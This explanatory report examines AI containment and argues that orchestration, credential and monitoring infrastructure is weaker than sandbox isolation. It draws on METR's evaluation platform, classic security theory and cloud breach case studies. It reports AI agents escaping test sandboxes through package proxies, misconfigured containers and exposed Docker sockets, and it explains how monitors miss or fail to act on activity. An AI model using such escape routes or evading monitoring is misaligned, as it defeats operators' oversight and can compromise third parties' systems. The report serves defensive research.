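# Orchestration and monitoring infrastructure as the weak point in AI containment

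## What holds an AI system inside its limits?

AI containment means keeping an AI system from reaching machines, data or networks that its operators did not intend it to reach. It matters most for AI agents, models that run commands, open files and call other services during a task. Developers and outside evaluators test these agents for dangerous skills such as hacking, so they run the agents' commands in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to anything outside it.

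An isolation boundary and a management layer hold an AI system inside its limits. The isolation boundary, or sandbox, separates running code from the host machine and from other code on it. The management layer starts the code, configures it, issues its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity and carry permissions) and records what it does. If containment fails mainly at the management layer, as some argue, better sandboxes would leave most of the problem unsolved. The issue became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI models under test bypassed their limits on internet access and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

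### Containers, virtual machines and network rules

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program through which all other programs get memory, files and network access. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, according to *Isolation Levels*, part of the manual for a test platform run by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models.

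A container bundles a program with the files it needs and gives it a private view of the disk, the network and the other running programs. This separates it from other programs, but all the ordinary containers on a machine share the same kernel. One kernel bug therefore exposes them all, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents, concludes that an agent that runs code it has generated needs something stronger than a standard container.

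A virtual machine provides stronger isolation than a container. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among virtual machines and keeps them apart. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Full virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. MicroVMs are lighter because they simulate only a few devices. One of them, Firecracker, boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds according to *Tracekit Box*, fast enough for every job to have its own machine. Kata Containers similarly runs each group of containers inside a light virtual machine. gVisor is a compromise between containers and virtual machines. It runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program, which handles a container's requests so that they don't go straight to the host's kernel. This slows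 down software that makes many such requests.

Operators can nest these barriers. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes* (2026) describes a test of escape skills in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so that a model that broke out of the container would still be cut off from real systems. But *Airlock* (2026), a proposal for hardware-backed sandboxes, cites agents that escaped from containers and from virtual machines, through misconfigurations as well as bugs.

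Traffic leaving a contained environment is called egress, and separate egress rules list the destinations that the environment may contact. In Kubernetes, the most common software for running containers in bulk, traffic is unrestricted until somebody applies a policy, as ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel* explains. By contrast, a sandbox on METR's platform can by default reach only the cluster's internal address book and its own sibling containers. Even a working rule does not stop data from going to a host on the permitted list, as METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* notes.

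### The parts of the management layer

An orchestrator such as Kubernetes decides where each workload runs and with what privileges. A workload is any program the infrastructure runs, including an agent's tools. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the orchestrator among six parts of a container platform that need protecting, separately from the host's operating system and the software that runs the containers. The separation is useful because the orchestrator can decide whether a workload gets a strong boundary. For example, Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation shows a policy that rejects any agent sandbox whose settings do not name gVisor, which provides such a boundary. Without that policy, the same request could produce an ordinary container.

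People and programs send commands to the orchestrator through a configuration interface, such as a dashboard, a command-line tool or a programming interface. Cloud companies use the term "control plane" for the part of the management layer that sends commands to machines. Anyone who gets into the control plane with enough permission can issue the same commands as its operator.

A credential store keeps keys and supplies them to the workloads that need them. The safest arrangement lets an agent use a service without seeing the key. Anthropic advises developers to do this by having a proxy add the credential to each outgoing request. Cloud machines can also get temporary credentials from the metadata service, a local service that provides a machine's settings. Code in a sandbox may be able to query this service unless something blocks access.

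Logging records what happened. Monitoring checks those records, or live activity, and raises an alarm. Charnock and colleagues separate three ways monitoring can fail: the monitor may not cover the activity, it may misjudge the activity, or it may raise a flag that nobody reviews in time.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes most of these functions in its definition of a sandbox, which requires mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence. It also distinguishes harm that escapes the sandbox from attacks that corrupt the test apparatus itself. A management layer is vulnerable to such attacks even if nothing has left the sandbox.

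### One evaluation, from request to stored log

METR's platform, Hawk, is a convenient example because its manual is public and unusually detailed. METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes it as a system for running evaluations at scale on Amazon's cloud. Hawk uses Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can complete a programming task. The researcher writes a configuration file naming the task, the agent and the model, and uses a command-line tool to submit it to Hawk's API server, which is the configuration interface. According to METR's *Architecture*, this server checks the researcher's identity token, validates the file and creates the job through Kubernetes. Its broad privileges let it launch workloads on the cluster and read stored logs on behalf of users whose permissions it has checked.

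Kubernetes creates two namespaces (partitions of the cluster), one for the program that will run the test and one for the sandbox. It attaches network rules and an identity to the job. It also rejects any pod configured to run with privileged status or to access the host's files, with one narrow exception.

METR treats the runner, the program that runs the test, as trusted. The runner installs software, has open access to the internet and, in one of Hawk's two credential modes, carries the access token of whoever launched the job. METR's *Security* warns that if an administrator launches the job in that mode, task code in the runner can use the administrator's powers. METR recommends separate identities for daily work and administration.

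The runner now has Kubernetes start the sandbox, where the agent's commands will run. The sandbox has no keys to AI models, cannot reach the host machine's metadata service, and has no internet access unless someone grants it. It is usually an ordinary container at Hawk's "standard" level, and normally runs under gVisor or in a microVM at the "strict" level.

The runner gets the agent's first move by sending the task to Middleman, a model proxy that is the credential store in this run. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes how the proxy checks whether the researcher may use the model, attaches the provider's key and forwards the request. Middleman also logs the call. If the model replies with a command, the runner passes it into the sandbox, usually through the Kubernetes API, then collects the output and sends it back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

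The sandbox's network rules do not apply to that command channel, which the runner needs to carry out the agent's commands and score the result. AISI built Inspect around the same separation, with the framework sending commands in from outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) raises the possibility that a future agent might use injection attacks to try to reach the framework's own code.

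If the task needs a software package from the internet, a strict sandbox usually fetches it through an egress proxy outside its boundary. This proxy can reach the open internet and may hold a credential for the destination. It allows downloads from permitted hosts, refuses most uploads, and keeps a log that METR describes as best effort.

To save its results, the runner uses a token broker, which exchanges the researcher's token for short-lived cloud credentials that give access only to this evaluation's folder. Hawk can also require proof of which job is making the request. That requirement is off by default in user-token mode, so a mismatch there triggers a warning but doesn't always block the request. The runner then writes the log to storage, which triggers an import job with permission to add rows to a results database. The researcher reads the results in a web viewer through the API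 server, which checks permissions again.

The agent's commands run only in the sandbox, which has very few privileges. The services around the sandbox have more, and several of them must accept input from it, such as command output, package requests and log entries. These services are part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure could break the system's security. The reliability of the system's records also depends on this base. METR cautions that anyone who can write to Middleman's traffic log could forge an entry, and advises operators to give only Middleman that permission.

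### Three claims in one sentence

"Containment fails mainly at the management layer" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

- The entry claim is about order: the first thing to fail is usually a management component.
- The damage claim is about consequences. Whatever failed first, a management component, typically a stored credential, turns a foothold (the first limited access an intruder gains) into serious harm.
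- The detection claim is about time. The harm runs on because logging and monitoring do not lead anyone to stop it.

An incident that METR (2026) disclosed fits all three, although the intruder came from outside and no AI system escaped. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page. A flaw in the application silently disabled the login, leaving the agents' dashboard open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the dashboard and took a key for METR's account with a model developer. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious errors, the usage dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users, and the key had no spending limit.

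In other cases, one claim can hold without the other. In May 2026 METR left exposed a database query tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher reported it, and METR found no sign that the attackers then probing its systems had discovered the flaw. A management component had failed first, but no damage followed. If an agent instead escaped its container through a kernel bug and then found a key to the whole cluster on the host, that would count against the entry claim and for the damage claim.

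The damage claim is the hardest to establish because it depends on how far the intruder would have got without the credential. An incident report may give the dates and order of events and still leave that unknown.

### How to code a case

To test the claims against the public record, we use three codes to classify what failed in each case. Each case gets one code for its first failure and, where the record shows how a foothold became serious harm, a second code for that step.

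- Isolation boundary defeated: a barrier was in place and working as configured, and code got through by exploiting a flaw in it.
- Management component defeated or misused: somebody, or an agent, exploited a flaw in a management component, or used the component or its credentials in a way the owner did not intend. A dashboard with no working login belongs here, since the intruder operates the dashboard itself.
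- Boundary left open by configuration or by choice: nobody had to defeat anything, because the barrier was missing, switched off or had a gap that the operator had put there.

People may leave a boundary open deliberately. None of Hawk's hardened sandboxes can use a graphics processor, so researchers must run any part of a task that needs one in an ordinary container. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents run them without a sandbox.

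An escape through a misconfiguration can be classified as either a boundary left open or the misuse of a management component. AISI found that advanced models, when told to try, could reliably escape through common misconfigurations, and gave two examples. The first is a privileged container, which counts as a boundary left open because the operator has turned off much of the separation from the host. The second is an exposed Docker socket, the channel through which Docker, a popular container program, receives commands. An agent that finds the socket inside the sandbox can send those commands itself, so this case counts as the misuse of a management component.

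Supporting services, the shared services that a contained workload is allowed to use, are harder to classify. OpenAI's models got out through a package proxy, which fetches software for machines with no internet access of their own. Hawk's egress proxy decides which requests may pass and keeps a log, so it performs two management functions, authorisation and monitoring. A plain mirror that only hands out copies of packages performs neither function and is closer to an opening in the isolation boundary. A flaw in it resembles a flaw in one of a virtual machine's simulated devices. Because such services can reasonably be classified either way, a count of cases should give the result both with and without them in the management layer.

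Misconfigured network routes are hard to classify because a network rule is part of the barrier around the code, but writing and applying it is the management layer's job. Charnock and colleagues cite test machines at Anthropic that had live internet access by mistake, from which models compromised three organisations' production systems, and a sandbox at Meta whose misconfiguration let an internal model reach the internet. Counting every wrong setting as a management failure would make the entry claim close to true by definition, but if every open route counted as a boundary failure, the claim would lose cases in which no barrier gave way. This report therefore lists these cases under "left open", except where the record shows that an operator wrote the right rule and the management software failed to apply it.

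## Why might the management layer be weaker than the isolation boundary?

The theoretical case comes from research in the 1970s and 1980s on multi-user computers. Programs that manage other programs need broad privileges and must accept requests from many sources, so a flaw in one may be easier to reach and more damaging than a flaw in a simple barrier. The argument is weaker if the barrier is itself complex.

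### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The confinement problem is how to ensure that the program does its job without passing the data to the program's owner. AI containment also involves getting useful work from code that nobody fully trusts, but it is a broader problem because an agent can do harm by acting on other systems as well as by leaking data.

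Lampson listed ways the program could leak data. It could save the data in a file that its owner can read, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. It could vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program could read a message in the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information. The program could also encode data in the bill for its services, a legitimate channel that the system needs because the owner must receive a copy. A restricted format for bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. In an AI evaluation, logs, usage records and test results are similar to the bill, since they leave the sandbox by design and the agent's behaviour affects what they contain.

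A program that never calls another program cannot leak data, but Lampson thought it impractical to forbid such calls because most programs need the supervisor, the part of the operating system that handles files, input and output. He therefore proposed that any program called by a confined program must itself be confined or trusted. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it must be trusted. Lampson argued that designers could make a supervisor trustworthy if they listed every channel through which data could leak and blocked each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

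*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems (2026)* similarly argues that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if the agent can use helper tools outside it. METR's egress proxy is one such tool, so under Lampson's rule METR has to trust it. Each service an operator adds outside the sandbox is another component the operator must trust.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

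The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. In a report on this problem, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a legitimate user might be malicious and able to run any program. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three requirements:

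- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must be tamper-proof and small. Anderson applied this reasoning to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the supervisor for input or output, and most of the supervisor ran without that restriction. The supervisor was therefore part of the security apparatus, yet with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

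Organisations could instead hire "tiger teams" to attack a system and look for flaws. Anderson doubted the value of this because a failed attack would not show whether the system was secure, and no known team had yet failed anyway.

On METR's platform, the runner and the API server are exempt from the sandbox's restrictions but can affect what happens inside it. By Anderson's reasoning, this makes them part of the security apparatus. Together with Kubernetes and the various proxies, they make that apparatus much too large to meet his third requirement, that it can be completely analyzed and tested.

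This apparatus is the platform's trusted computing base. *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation* (Murray, Milos and Hand, 2008) distinguishes components in the trusted computing base from those that a system only depends on. For example, a program may depend on other code to load it from disk, but that code is outside the trusted computing base if it cannot read or corrupt the program's data. By this test, a management service must be trusted if it can start a privileged workload, but not if it can only delay a job.

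### Privilege, sharing and confused deputies

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for secure systems. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use rarely reveals unwanted paths to data, so they have to be found by inspection, which is practical only for a small design. Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong.

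The principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the machinery that users share, because anything shared is a possible path between them. Shared machinery must also be secure enough for all its users, which is harder than satisfying one. The principle is still in NIST's catalogue of security controls, according to myctrl.tools' *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism*. A management layer usually goes against it, since one orchestrator or credential store serves many workloads.

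Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out a legitimate user, and somebody soon notices. In a system that allows everything no rule forbids, a mistake may let an intruder in unnoticed. Kubernetes takes this riskier approach to network traffic by default.

Another difficulty is that permissions can change. To find out whether someone can read a file, an auditor must also check whether that person can change the file's permissions, or change who is allowed to change them. These questions arise constantly in a management layer because granting permissions is one of its functions.

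*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company later wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so it let the compiler write files in the directory where the compiler was stored. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

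The operating system correctly found that the compiler had permission to write to the file, so nobody had broken through a barrier. The compiler's code had also been correct when written, and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the new permission. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the user and the company and could not keep the two apart. Tymshare let programs choose which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would write debugging output using a token from the user, who had no token for the billing file and so could not send output there. This suggests that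 better design can prevent some failures in the management layer.

An AI evaluation platform contains many deputies, such as the METR server that reads stored logs on researchers' behalf. The agent can become a deputy too. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that it is dangerous to make credentials automatically available wherever an agent runs, and that systems for building, testing and releasing software can amplify an agent's privileges. Because agents turn the content they read into commands, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends treating them as untrusted tenants and using the infrastructure to separate data from commands. But this makes security depend more on the infrastructure.

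### From these principles to the management layer

The argument against the management layer has five steps:

1. It must hold privileges, since it cannot start workloads or issue credentials without them.
2. It must be reachable, because users send it requests and workloads send it results.
3. It usually serves many workloads, so one compromise can affect all of them.
4. It has large interfaces, because each of its functions brings new kinds of input to check.
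5. It changes often as operators add users, tools and permissions, and any of these changes can make a previously safe arrangement unsafe.

The management layer gives an attacker more openings to try and more to gain from each. An isolation boundary can avoid much of this exposure because it has a narrow job, can accept few kinds of request, and doesn't have to change whenever a new user joins.

The designers of Xen, a widely used hypervisor, kept the isolation boundary small partly by moving work into the management layer, a privileged virtual machine called Dom0 that manages the others. Creating a virtual machine requires a program to write its initial contents into memory, and the designers put this complicated code in Dom0 instead of the hypervisor. Murray and colleagues found that every program with administrator privileges in Dom0 therefore belonged to the trusted computing base of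 every other virtual machine. An administrator could add such programs at any time, so the trusted computing base was "both indefinitely large and dynamic".

Murray and colleagues also argued that lines of code alone are a poor measure of risk. They thought critical errors come mainly from code that handles outside input, and would accept a larger trusted computing base in return for a simpler interface. If they are right, the variety of requests a management layer accepts may matter more than its size.

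Counts of Xen's flaws give the theory less support. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Colp, Nanavati et al., 2011) examined 23 reported vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit from inside a virtual machine. Two were in the hypervisor and 21 were in services that Dom0 provided. Of those 21, 16 were in simulated or shared devices and five were in management components. This report treats simulated and shared devices as part of the isolation boundary, so the boundary accounts for 18 of the 23.

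A later study, *Deconstructing Xen*, found that 144 of 191 vulnerabilities were in the core hypervisor rather than Dom0. Xen had grown from 45,000 lines of code in version 2.0 to 270,000 in version 4.0. Vulnerability counts depend on where researchers look, and they leave out stolen credentials and operators' mistakes. Still, these figures show that a real isolation boundary can be much larger than the theory assumes.

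Li, Koh and Nieh, in *Protecting Cloud Virtual Machines from Commodity Hypervisor and Host Operating System Exploits*, also saw the growth of hypervisors as a security risk. They designed a hypervisor in which a small trusted core controls access to each virtual machine's data, while an untrusted part without that access does most of the complex work. An ordinary container is further from this ideal because it shares the host's kernel. The argument that the management layer is weaker than the isolation boundary is therefore strongest when a complex management layer is compared with a deliberately small virtual-machine boundary.

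### How sharing changes the damage

An example with invented numbers shows why sharing matters. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 evaluations, one after another, and an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of defeating a barrier in each. The probability that every attempt fails is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one success is about 63%.

If each run has a private boundary, each success frees only one run. On average, one of the 1,000 runs escapes.

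If the barrier is a shared service that stays open once an agent defeats it, the probability of at least one success is still 63%, but the service is open for many more runs. Run number *n* has an open service if any attempt up to and including its own has succeeded, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Adding this up over all 1,000 runs gives an average of about 368 runs with an open service.

Fast detection would remove most of this difference. If the operator restored the service after every ten affected runs, even without fixing the flaw, the average would fall from 368 to about ten. With private boundaries, the average stays at one run however slowly the operator responds, provided an escaped agent cannot interfere with other runs.

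The result assumes that the chance of escape is independent in each run. The 0.1% might instead be the probability that the software contains a flaw that the agent can exploit every time. The chance of any escape over 1,000 runs would then remain 0.1%, but if the flaw existed, the agent would escape in every run. Private boundaries would not help, because they would all be copies of the same flawed software. Boundaries are also not fully private when many sandboxes run on one machine, since an agent that takes over the host may reach the other sandboxes.

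### Early work on AI containment

The first papers on AI containment already covered more than the isolation boundary. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. It calls for a container that blocks unintended communication, protects logs, keeps the AI from removing its monitors, and restores the hardware to a clean state after each test. Experiments that share hardware should not be able to communicate. The paper also warns that an AI might gain high-level control through its outputs, which would let it bypass several layers of defence at once.

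Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, considered weaknesses in the sandbox itself a pressing concern. They searched a public vulnerability database and found that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. But they also argued that physically disconnecting the system from the internet would not be enough, because this would not protect the test results, the monitoring systems or the hardware.

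By 2017, researchers had identified management and configuration as containment problems. They expected the main difficulty to be adapting existing sandboxes to clusters of computers. Each machine would run the untrusted AI alongside a highly privileged program that enforced the limits, and the system would need careful configuration. They feared that if the configuration was too irritating, researchers using the system would disable something important to get their work done. These were predictions about future systems, made before today's agents existed.

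### Is the distinction only verbal?

One objection is that the distinction between the management layer and the isolation boundary is only verbal, because a failure of either is a failure of the trusted computing base. An orchestrator that can start a privileged workload can give that workload a way around the boundary, so it belongs to the trusted computing base just as the hypervisor does. Anderson's second requirement leads to the same conclusion, since anything that can bypass the checks is part of the security apparatus.

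The objection is correct that an operator has to trust both the orchestrator and the hypervisor, since even a perfect hypervisor offers no protection if the orchestrator can be made to start a workload outside it. But two components can be equally critical and still differ in size, in how they are maintained and in how their problems are fixed.

Engineers can measure and change the difference in size. Murray and colleagues moved the code that builds Xen's virtual machines out of Dom0's general software and into a small virtual machine of its own. The hypervisor, Dom0's kernel and part of the building code still had to be trusted, but the administrator's other programs did not. Colp and colleagues went further and divided Dom0's work among nine kinds of single-purpose virtual machine. Both projects reduced the risk from management software without replacing the hypervisor. They also show that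 the line between the two layers depends on design, since engineers can move functions across it.

A management layer needs different upkeep from an isolation boundary because much of its security depends on settings specific to one operator. A hypervisor's developers can fix a flaw once and send the same update to everyone, but they cannot know which of an operator's users should have access to which logs, or whether a permission granted last week has created a confused deputy. Testing a configuration once is therefore not enough. Singh and colleagues argue that a claim of containment needs a record that the relevant control was active during the run. An isolation boundary needs such evidence too, because an operator can switch it off, but it usually has fewer settings to check.

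The two layers also need different remedies. An operator can respond to a sandbox flaw by installing an update or switching to a stronger sandbox. Neither would have stopped the attacker who stole METR's key, because the key worked from outside. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends being able to revoke credentials, block traffic at the proxy, freeze work queues and shut down sandboxes immediately, with regular drills to check that these measures work quickly. The measures all rely on the management layer, so an intruder who controls enough of it may be able to prevent or reverse them.

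## How have metadata services and stored credentials turned small flaws into large breaches?

An intruder usually needs a valid credential to misuse the management layer. In several large cloud breaches, such credentials were easy to steal or gave much more access than their owners realised. The intruders were people, not AI systems. These breaches became well known because intruders could do so much damage with the credentials, so they show how this kind of breach unfolds but are poor evidence of how common it is.

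### How a cloud machine gets its credentials

Suppose a shop runs its website on a rented virtual machine and keeps its invoices in the cloud company's storage service. The storage service is separate from the machine and refuses requests without a valid credential, so the website needs one. The shop's developers could save a permanent key among the website's files. But people copy files into backups and code libraries, and anyone who finds the key there can use it until somebody revokes it. A temporary credential does less harm if it leaks, because it expires, typically within hours. The website then needs a steady supply of new ones, which the metadata service provides:

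1. The shop's operator defines a role, a named set of permissions such as reading the invoice folder, and assigns it to the machine.
2. The website sends a request to the metadata service, at an address that works only from inside the machine.
3. The metadata service replies with temporary credentials for the role.
4. The website uses them in its requests to the storage service, which checks what the role may do.

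The original metadata service answered requests from any program inside the machine without requiring a password. This was convenient because a new machine has no secret to prove its identity with. But websites often make requests on behalf of strangers. For example, a site that shows link previews has to fetch the pages that visitors ask for. If it fetches any address without checking, a visitor may be able to make it request credentials from the metadata service and pass them back. Security engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery. The website becomes a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler did, because it can reach a service that the visitor cannot.

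The role determines how much the visitor can then do. The flaw exposes only the invoices if the role can read only the invoice folder, but it exposes everything in the shop's storage if the operator saved time by letting the role read all of it. The expiry time offers little protection while the flaw remains, since the visitor can request new credentials whenever the old ones expire.

An AI agent that can run commands on a machine can query the metadata service directly, without exploiting a website. METR can block its sandboxes from reaching the service because they don't need cloud credentials. The shop could not do the same because its website needs the credentials to work. Cloud companies have since made the service harder to exploit.

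### Capital One, 2019

Capital One, a US bank, stored credit card applications with Amazon's cloud business. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a software engineer and former Amazon employee, copied many of them. FBI agent Martini (2019) reconstructed the theft in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, using the bank's logs and Thompson's online posts. A misconfigured firewall allowed commands from outside to run on one of the bank's servers. Thompson used this flaw to get the credentials of a role belonging to the firewall, then used the role to list more than 700 storage folders and copy files from some of them.

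The complaint describes the flaw only as a firewall misconfiguration and does not mention the metadata service. Security analysts generally classify the flaw as server-side request forgery. In their reconstruction, the server passed Thompson's request to the metadata service and sent back the role's credentials.

The flaw led to a large breach because the firewall's role could read credit card applications. The firewall's job was to screen traffic to web applications, which would not normally require that access. The bank's logs suggest that the role rarely used it, if at all. The role did not normally list folders, and the logs for one of the stolen files show the role opening it only once in nearly seven months, on the day of the theft. If the bank had followed the principle of least privilege and given the role only the access it needed, the same flaw would have exposed much less data.

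Capital One said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada (quoted in Good Morning America, 2019). The bank counted about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers among the stolen data, while the complaint gives 120,000 and 77,000. The bank had encrypted or otherwise disguised some of the Social Security numbers, but not the applicants' names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories.

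Thompson copied files on 22 March. The bank found out only because Thompson later posted about the theft on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where another user saw the post and emailed the bank on 17 July. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige Thompson*, Capital One confirmed the intrusion two days later, 119 days after the copying, although its logs had contained the evidence throughout. The complaint gives a date only for the copying on 22 March, and an alarm would have had to sound that day to protect those files. A later alarm could only have shortened the time that Thompson held the data undiscovered, which limits how far the case supports the detection claim.

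In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up an effective way to assess risks before moving major systems to the public cloud, and for failing to correct the deficiencies in time (OCC, 2020). Capital One's internal audit had also missed "numerous weaknesses" in how the bank managed the cloud, according to the Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020).

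Capital One was one of many victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle Tech Worker Indicted on Federal Charges for Wire Fraud* (2019) refers to intrusions into the stored data of more than 30 companies. A jury later convicted Thompson of seven federal crimes, according to the department's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. Thompson had also used victims' computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

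Under the coding rule, the first failure was a boundary left open by configuration. Misuse of the role's credentials, which count as a management component, then made the breach serious. The case therefore supports the damage claim but not the entry claim. Someone who treats every firewall setting as part of the management layer would count it for both.

The complaint explains that virtual servers on one physical machine keep their data separate, and nothing in it suggests that the hypervisor, which enforces this separation, failed. Thompson did not need to break out of a virtual machine because the files were in a separate storage service, which the role could access over the network. Stronger isolation around the server would therefore have made no difference. A correct firewall setting would have kept Thompson out, and a narrower role would have greatly reduced the amount of data exposed.

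### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key, 2023

Thompson could do only what Capital One's role allowed, whereas Storm-0558, an espionage group linked to China, obtained a Microsoft key that let it create its own credentials. The main public account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government body of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

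When someone signs in to Microsoft email, an identity system creates a token naming the user and signs the token with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who holds the key can therefore make a token for any user the key covers, without that user's password. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, the kind people use for personal email.

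Microsoft's 2016 consumer key should no longer have worked in 2023. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed doing so. The company replaced its consumer keys infrequently and by hand until the process contributed to a major cloud outage, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that an active key was getting old.

The key also should not have worked on government and company accounts, which had separate keys. But at customers' request, Microsoft had created a single place to look up the active keys of both systems. As with Tymshare's compiler, the new feature made a safe arrangement unsafe. Microsoft had not adequately updated the software that checked tokens, so some applications, including email, no longer distinguished between the two kinds of key.

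With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It could have entered many more accounts, but Microsoft believes that it chose its targets selectively, partly to avoid detection. The key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications.

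The Cyber Safety Review Board also considered how far the group would have got without a working key. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, or had set an alert for old ones, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If the software had distinguished consumer keys from enterprise keys, the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer.

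### What Microsoft could not establish

Nobody has publicly explained how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, which ranged from an insider to a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it said the group had probably taken the key from a crash dump, the automatic record of a signing system's crash in April 2021. Microsoft said staff had moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, where the group could have reached it through an engineer's account it had compromised that year.

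Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until March 2024. The Board objected that customers had spent those months believing that Microsoft knew the cause. Not knowing how a key was lost is worrying because the owner cannot be sure of having closed the route.

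Microsoft still thought operational errors had most likely let the key out of the secure signing environment. It had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 compromise to the theft, and it lacked the logs that could have settled the question.

The first failure should be coded as unknown, because it is unclear how the group got the signing key. Staff may have moved the key out of the signing environment by mistake, which would mean a boundary was left open. The group may instead have broken into that environment and defeated an isolation boundary, though Microsoft found no evidence of a break-in. The second code is clearly the management layer, because the group misused a signing key and exploited a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, and both belong to that layer.

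Stronger virtual machines around the mail servers would not have helped, since the mail service accepted the forged tokens and opened the mailboxes itself. Isolating Microsoft's signing key might have helped. The Board recommended storing signing keys in isolated systems, such as dedicated hardware, and releasing them as little as possible. Isolation can protect part of the management layer in this way, but its failure there would be easy to mistake for simple credential theft.

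### The paid-for log that exposed the intrusion

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using a log of mailbox access that came only with a more expensive licence. The department's security team had used the log to write a rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alarm when applications opened mailboxes in unusual ways. The team noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule produced several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

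By then the group had been reading email for at least a month. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion might have started earlier, because the company usually kept these logs for only 30 days.

Few if any other victims had bought the same log. Microsoft switched on the extra logging once it had identified them, but this captured only later activity. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the group took its data, but records it supplied later showed access from 6 June. British investigators could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the UK victims had no such logs either. When the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recreated most of the attack, it concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the log, but victims who had not bought the log could not see them.

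The Board recommended that cloud companies give customers security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also accepted that buying the log would not have been enough, because few organisations studied this very large log in detail and a small one would struggle to. Similarly, Capital One's logs showed a firewall's role listing storage folders, which that role did not ordinarily do, yet nobody at the bank noticed until an outsider wrote in. The State Department had a similar record of unusual behaviour, but it also had a rule that flagged it and staff who followed up the alert.

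### Code Spaces, 2014

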